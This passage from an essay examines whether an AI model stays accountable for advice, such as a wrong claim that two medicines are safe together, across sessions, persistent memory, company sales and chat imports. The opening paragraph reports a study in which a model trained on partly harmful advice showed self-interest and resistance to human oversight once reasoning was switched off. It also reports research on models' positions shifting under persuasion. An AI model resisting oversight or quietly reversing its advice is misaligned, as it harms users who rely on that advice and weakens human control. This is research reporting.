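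The researchers should also vary how long the model reasons. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and then tested it for self-interest, resistance to human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. With reasoning switched on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, but its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. So if a company shortens its assistant's reasoning to save money, that may expose a change that has been in the weights for months.

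These tests would not show whether Thursday's user is talking to a new speaker. It helps to imagine the reverse of an update, in which only the company changes. Suppose that on Tuesday night the company sells its assistant to another firm, which runs the same weights under the same name but takes on none of the seller's debts. If the weights or the persona made the commitment, it passes to the buyer with them. But if the pills have made the user ill, it seems right to seek compensation from the seller, which offered the assistant on Monday. The buyer should still warn the user once it learns of the mistake, just as a pharmacy's new owner would after finding a dangerous error in the previous owner's notes.

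## What persistent memory changes

So far, the chatbot has had no record on Thursday of Monday's conversation. But many people now use assistants that keep some information from earlier conversations, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer persistent memory. These features mostly store information other than answers like Monday's about the medicines. If that answer were stored, the assistant could take it back on Thursday without the user having to paste anything.

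### How the features developed

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT's users on 13 February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that users could ask the chatbot to remember something or let it pick up details itself. The examples were facts about users, such as that one ran a coffee shop and another had a toddler who loved jellyfish. By September 2024, both free and paying users had the feature. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, at first only for paying customers.

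Google had done much the same for Gemini's paying subscribers two months earlier, as Citron announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (2025). According to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*, Anthropic began letting Claude search past chats in August 2025, gave business customers a memory feature in September, and then extended it to individual subscribers.

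In late 2026 all three companies let users see and change at least some of what their assistants remember. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that Google added in November. The page sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work and relationships, and shows a history of changes.

Users can also take their memories to a rival company. Google introduced tools for this in March 2026 (Sanglaji, *Make the switch*, 2026) and was still promoting them in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026). Anthropic lets people move memories into and out of Claude.

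### What the assistants store

The simplest method is to keep a list of notes outside the model. During a chat, the service adds a short note when the user asks it to remember something or the model identifies something worth keeping. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's early notes depended on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Claude now writes its notes without needing such a cue. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files, one for each topic, which users can read, edit or delete.

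After Monday's conversation, the most likely note would be something like "Takes both medicines," which records a fact about the user but not the assistant's answer. If the user had said, "Remember that these two are fine together," the note might preserve the claim but not who made it. A note could also leave out hedges. If the assistant had said that the medicines were probably safe together but that the user should check with a pharmacist, the note "Can take both medicines together" would be a much firmer claim than the assistant made.

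The second method is a summary of many chats. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming", a background process that reads past conversations and works out what ChatGPT should remember about the user. It also updates the summary over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This helps with restaurant recommendations, but it is a poor way to keep track of claims, because a speaker has to know what a claim was to withdraw it. If the process replaced "safe together" with "not safe together", Thursday's session would have the right answer but no sign that the user had received the wrong one.

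Users can correct the summary that ChatGPT shows them, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary is only a high-level view of what the chatbot may use. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original source.

Searching transcripts is a much better way to hold a chatbot to what it said. *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) reports Shlok Khemani's findings on how the first version of Claude's memory worked. Each conversation started blank, and when the user asked about an earlier one, Claude searched the raw text of past chats rather than summaries. Claude's paying users can still do this. If they ask what they discussed about the medicines, the service finds matching passages and adds them to the text the model is reading, with links to the original chats. A search can therefore return the assistant's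 exact sentence, along with any hedge if the passage is long enough to include it. The user can delete the old chat but usually can't change what the chatbot said in it.

Whichever method a product uses, it inserts the remembered material into the new session as text, so the assistant learns about an earlier conversation by reading about it. A saved record may not reach a session where it is relevant, since ChatGPT looks for past material only when it seems likely to improve a reply. ChatGPT may list the sources it used below the reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list can be incomplete.

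In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not delete a note that came from it. A user who deletes old chats might therefore lose the only copy of Monday's answer while the assistant keeps a note that the user takes both medicines. That note would record what the user did because of the answer, but not that the assistant had given the answer.

### How well the memories work

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests whether assistants can keep up with information that changes. It uses simulated conversations between an assistant and ten invented professionals over a week, a month and three months. The three-month version has an average of 1,991 sessions per person, with about 1,171 additions, updates and deletions of information. Updates and deletions make up 37% of these changes. Answering a question requires information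 from 28 sessions on average, whereas 85% of the questions in LongMemEval, an earlier benchmark, need no more than two.

Their scoring system penalizes an assistant for using information that is out of date:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

Here P is the share of the required facts that the reply includes, F is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all these facts that are outdated. Suppose a good film recommendation has to reflect three of the user's current tastes and ignore one abandoned taste. A reply that reflects all four has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = ¼, so it scores 0.75. It would get full marks on a test that checked only for the current tastes.

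Uddin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the conversations themselves and found that the models often reused outdated information. Six specialized memory systems did only slightly better. All six used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, to write their answers, so a newer model might give better answers from the same memories. OpenAI reports that its 2026 system is better than its predecessors at recalling facts about users, following their preferences and accounting for the passage of time.

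None of these tests shows whether an assistant can report what it told someone. Memora's memories are of users' preferences, activities and goals, and OpenAI's three aims also concern the user. Memora's scoring might even penalize an honest retraction. If an assistant said, "On Monday I told you these were safe together, and I was wrong," it would be repeating outdated information, which the scoring is meant to discourage. A benchmark for commitment would have to distinguish relying on an old claim from mentioning it to retract it.

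### More context, different answers

Persistent memory can change an assistant's answers because it gives the model more text to read, so it won't necessarily make the assistant more consistent.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to do, and then asked again. In some trials a model debated the question with another model or listened to its attempts at persuasion, for up to ten rounds. These questions concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. In other trials the questions were political, and the model read up to 80,000 words by writers of one political leaning or did its own research online. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that shifted:

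| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The models' actions changed too. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, and after the debates GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases. Under persuasion, stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while the changes in behaviour kept growing as the conversation went on.

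These models are more than a year old, and models often disagree on the moral and safety questions they were asked, so an answer about a well-known pair of medicines would probably change less. The experiments also built up text within a single session instead of using a product's memory feature, which usually inserts far less. Still, they give a reason not to assume that memory guarantees consistency. If a user has spent months telling an assistant that doctors are too cautious, and the service supplies a summary of those chats on Thursday, the assistant may be more inclined to call the medicines safe than it would be in a blank session.

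### Whose memories are they?

A person who remembers giving advice usually remembers it as something she did. An assistant with persistent memory has a written record of the advice, which it might treat as something it did or as something someone else did.

The experiments in *Who Flips?* and *OP-Bench* suggest that models give weight to what they are told about earlier sessions, but the models might just be deferring to whatever is in the text. The experiments don't show that models would treat a stored claim as their own to defend or withdraw.

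At present, the notes record little of the assistant's own past. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes a prompt that users can give their old assistant to get every memory it has stored about them. The prompt lists the user's instructions, personal details, projects, tools and preferences, and any corrections the user has made to the assistant's behaviour, all to be kept in the user's words where possible. The list doesn't include what the assistant has told the user, though a final request for "any other stored context" might bring some of that in.

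A pharmacy keeps similar files on its customers. A new pharmacist who reads that a customer takes two medicines knows something useful about him, but she still doesn't know what her predecessor told him about them.

### Can a memory make something answerable?

Memory gives an assistant at least part of a record, which lets it acknowledge an earlier claim. Someone who agrees with Parfit about survival might argue that memory also connects the sessions themselves. If memories carry over from each session to the next, overlapping links could join Monday's session to Thursday's. The speaker would then be the model together with one user's stored memories, or the user's own assistant. It would outlast any single conversation, unlike a thread, and it would have a history, unlike the persona.

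This idea makes the bearer depend on files that people can delete, edit and copy, although it is appealing and fits how people talk about an assistant that "knows" them.

Deletion causes the same problem for memory as it does for threads. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that if the owner of an organization's account turns memory off, the service immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organization. If those memories made the assistant answerable, the owner could cancel whatever it owed to hundreds of colleagues by changing a setting. The assistant could also never owe anything lasting to people who use Claude's incognito chats, which the service doesn't save to memory. But a customer who wants privacy and asks a pharmacist not to keep a note of their conversation is still entitled to a correction if the advice was wrong.

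Suppose the boot shop's chatbot has a memory that customers can edit. The chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her boots, and she changes the stored figure to 90. In the next session, the chatbot reads the note and confirms that she has 90 days. The shop never originally offered her 90 days, so the edited note can't commit the shop to that period. The chatbot's new statement might commit the shop if she had relied on it in good faith, but she knows that she changed the figure herself.

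Because users can edit an assistant's memory, it is weak evidence even of what the assistant said, unless the service keeps the earlier versions. Gemini's history of changes could help, and ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans. The audit log in Claude's business accounts does not include individual members' edits.

Imported memories raise a stranger problem. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload their whole chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and continue the old chats in Gemini. Suppose a user talks to ChatGPT on Monday, then opens the imported chat in Gemini on Thursday and asks, "Are you sure?" Gemini's service supplies the earlier text as the chat's history, as a single service does when it continues a thread with a new model. If that is enough for the thread to continue, a Google product has become the party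 that told the user the medicines were safe. The original chat may still be in the user's ChatGPT account, so products from two rival companies would both count as having made the same claim.

When a user imports a chat from OpenAI's product into Gemini, it is simpler to say that OpenAI's product gave the answer and Google's product has a copy of it. Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* notes that imported chats appear with a special icon, so users can tell where they came from. If Gemini says it is sure of the answer, it makes its own claim, for which Google may be accountable. If it says the answer was wrong, this helps the user but does not withdraw the answer on OpenAI's behalf.

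The services keep memories by account, so if the user's sister asks the assistant from her own account why it called the medicines safe, its memory contains nothing from Monday. On the view that each user has their own assistant, she is asking a different assistant from the one that gave the answer. The same problem could arise within one user's account. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project (a group of related chats), and searches inside a project cover only that project. A user who asked about the medicines in a project called "Health" and complained outside it would, by the same reasoning, be complaining to a different assistant. We don't think that a hospital's promises lapse when a patient moves between departments, even if the departments can't read each other's files.

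### What memory takes away

Memory affects how much we can excuse, even if it doesn't decide who is committed. A pharmacist with amnesia who contradicts the advice she gave on Monday can plead that she forgot it, but not if her note of it is open in front of her. If an assistant can behave badly at all, it behaves just as badly when it has found its earlier answer and reverses it without saying so.

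The company decides what its assistant stores. If the assistant can remember a user's taste in hotels, the company can hardly claim that remembering advice about medicines was impossible. Anthropic describes memory as turning Claude from "a stateless chat interface into a knowledgeable collaborator". This kind of description encourages users to expect the assistant to remember on Thursday what it said on Monday, which will make it harder for the company to defend a contradiction on the ground that the two sessions were separate.

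However, the details that make a claim about medicines worth remembering are also details about someone's health, which is a good reason not to store everything. By default, Claude doesn't save health information to memory. Users can choose to include it, but turning the setting on doesn't add anything from earlier conversations. So with the default settings, Claude would probably save no note about the medicines from Monday's conversation. A paying user could still ask Claude on Thursday to search for the old chat, and Claude could then quote its answer and withdraw it, but the user would have to think of asking.

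A note that the user takes both medicines could be more valuable than a record of the claim. If the user later asked for something to treat a headache, an assistant with that note might notice the dangerous combination and warn them. Since the note wouldn't mention Monday's answer, the assistant would probably assume the user or a doctor had chosen the combination. The user would be safer, but the assistant would not have acknowledged what it said on Monday.

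The customer with the boots needs less from her chatbot's memory. Having the chatbot remember her shoe size and interest in hiking won't help her return the boots. The shop would do better to keep a record with her order of the refund period the chatbot quoted, including the date and exact words, where staff can read it and customers can't change it. An ordinary business record like this would be just as useful if the chatbot had no memory.

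### What would settle the point

Researchers could measure how much of what an assistant has said remains in its memory by opening new accounts and asking several hundred questions, including some that draw hedged answers. A week later, they would compare the stored memories with the transcripts and count how many of the assistant's claims remained, how many had kept their hedges, and how many were stored as facts with no record of who said them. They would also repeat some of the questions to see whether the assistant mentioned any changes in its answers.

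To test whether a model treats a stored claim as its own, researchers could place the same false sentence in its memory under three labels: the assistant told the user this, another company's assistant told the user this, or the user read it somewhere. A model that corrected the error every time but apologized only under the first label would at least be distinguishing its own claims from those of other sources. If it apologized under all three, the apology would only be a polite response to the error.

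Neither experiment would show who was committed, but a mix-up of memories could. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe together, and an engineer then accidentally swaps that user's stored memories with another customer's. The assistant apologizes to the other customer for the advice and tells the user that they have never discussed medicines. If the stored memories were what made the assistant answerable, the user would now have to complain through the other customer's account. It seems much more sensible to complain to the company, which owes the user a correction and both customers an explanation of the mix-up.
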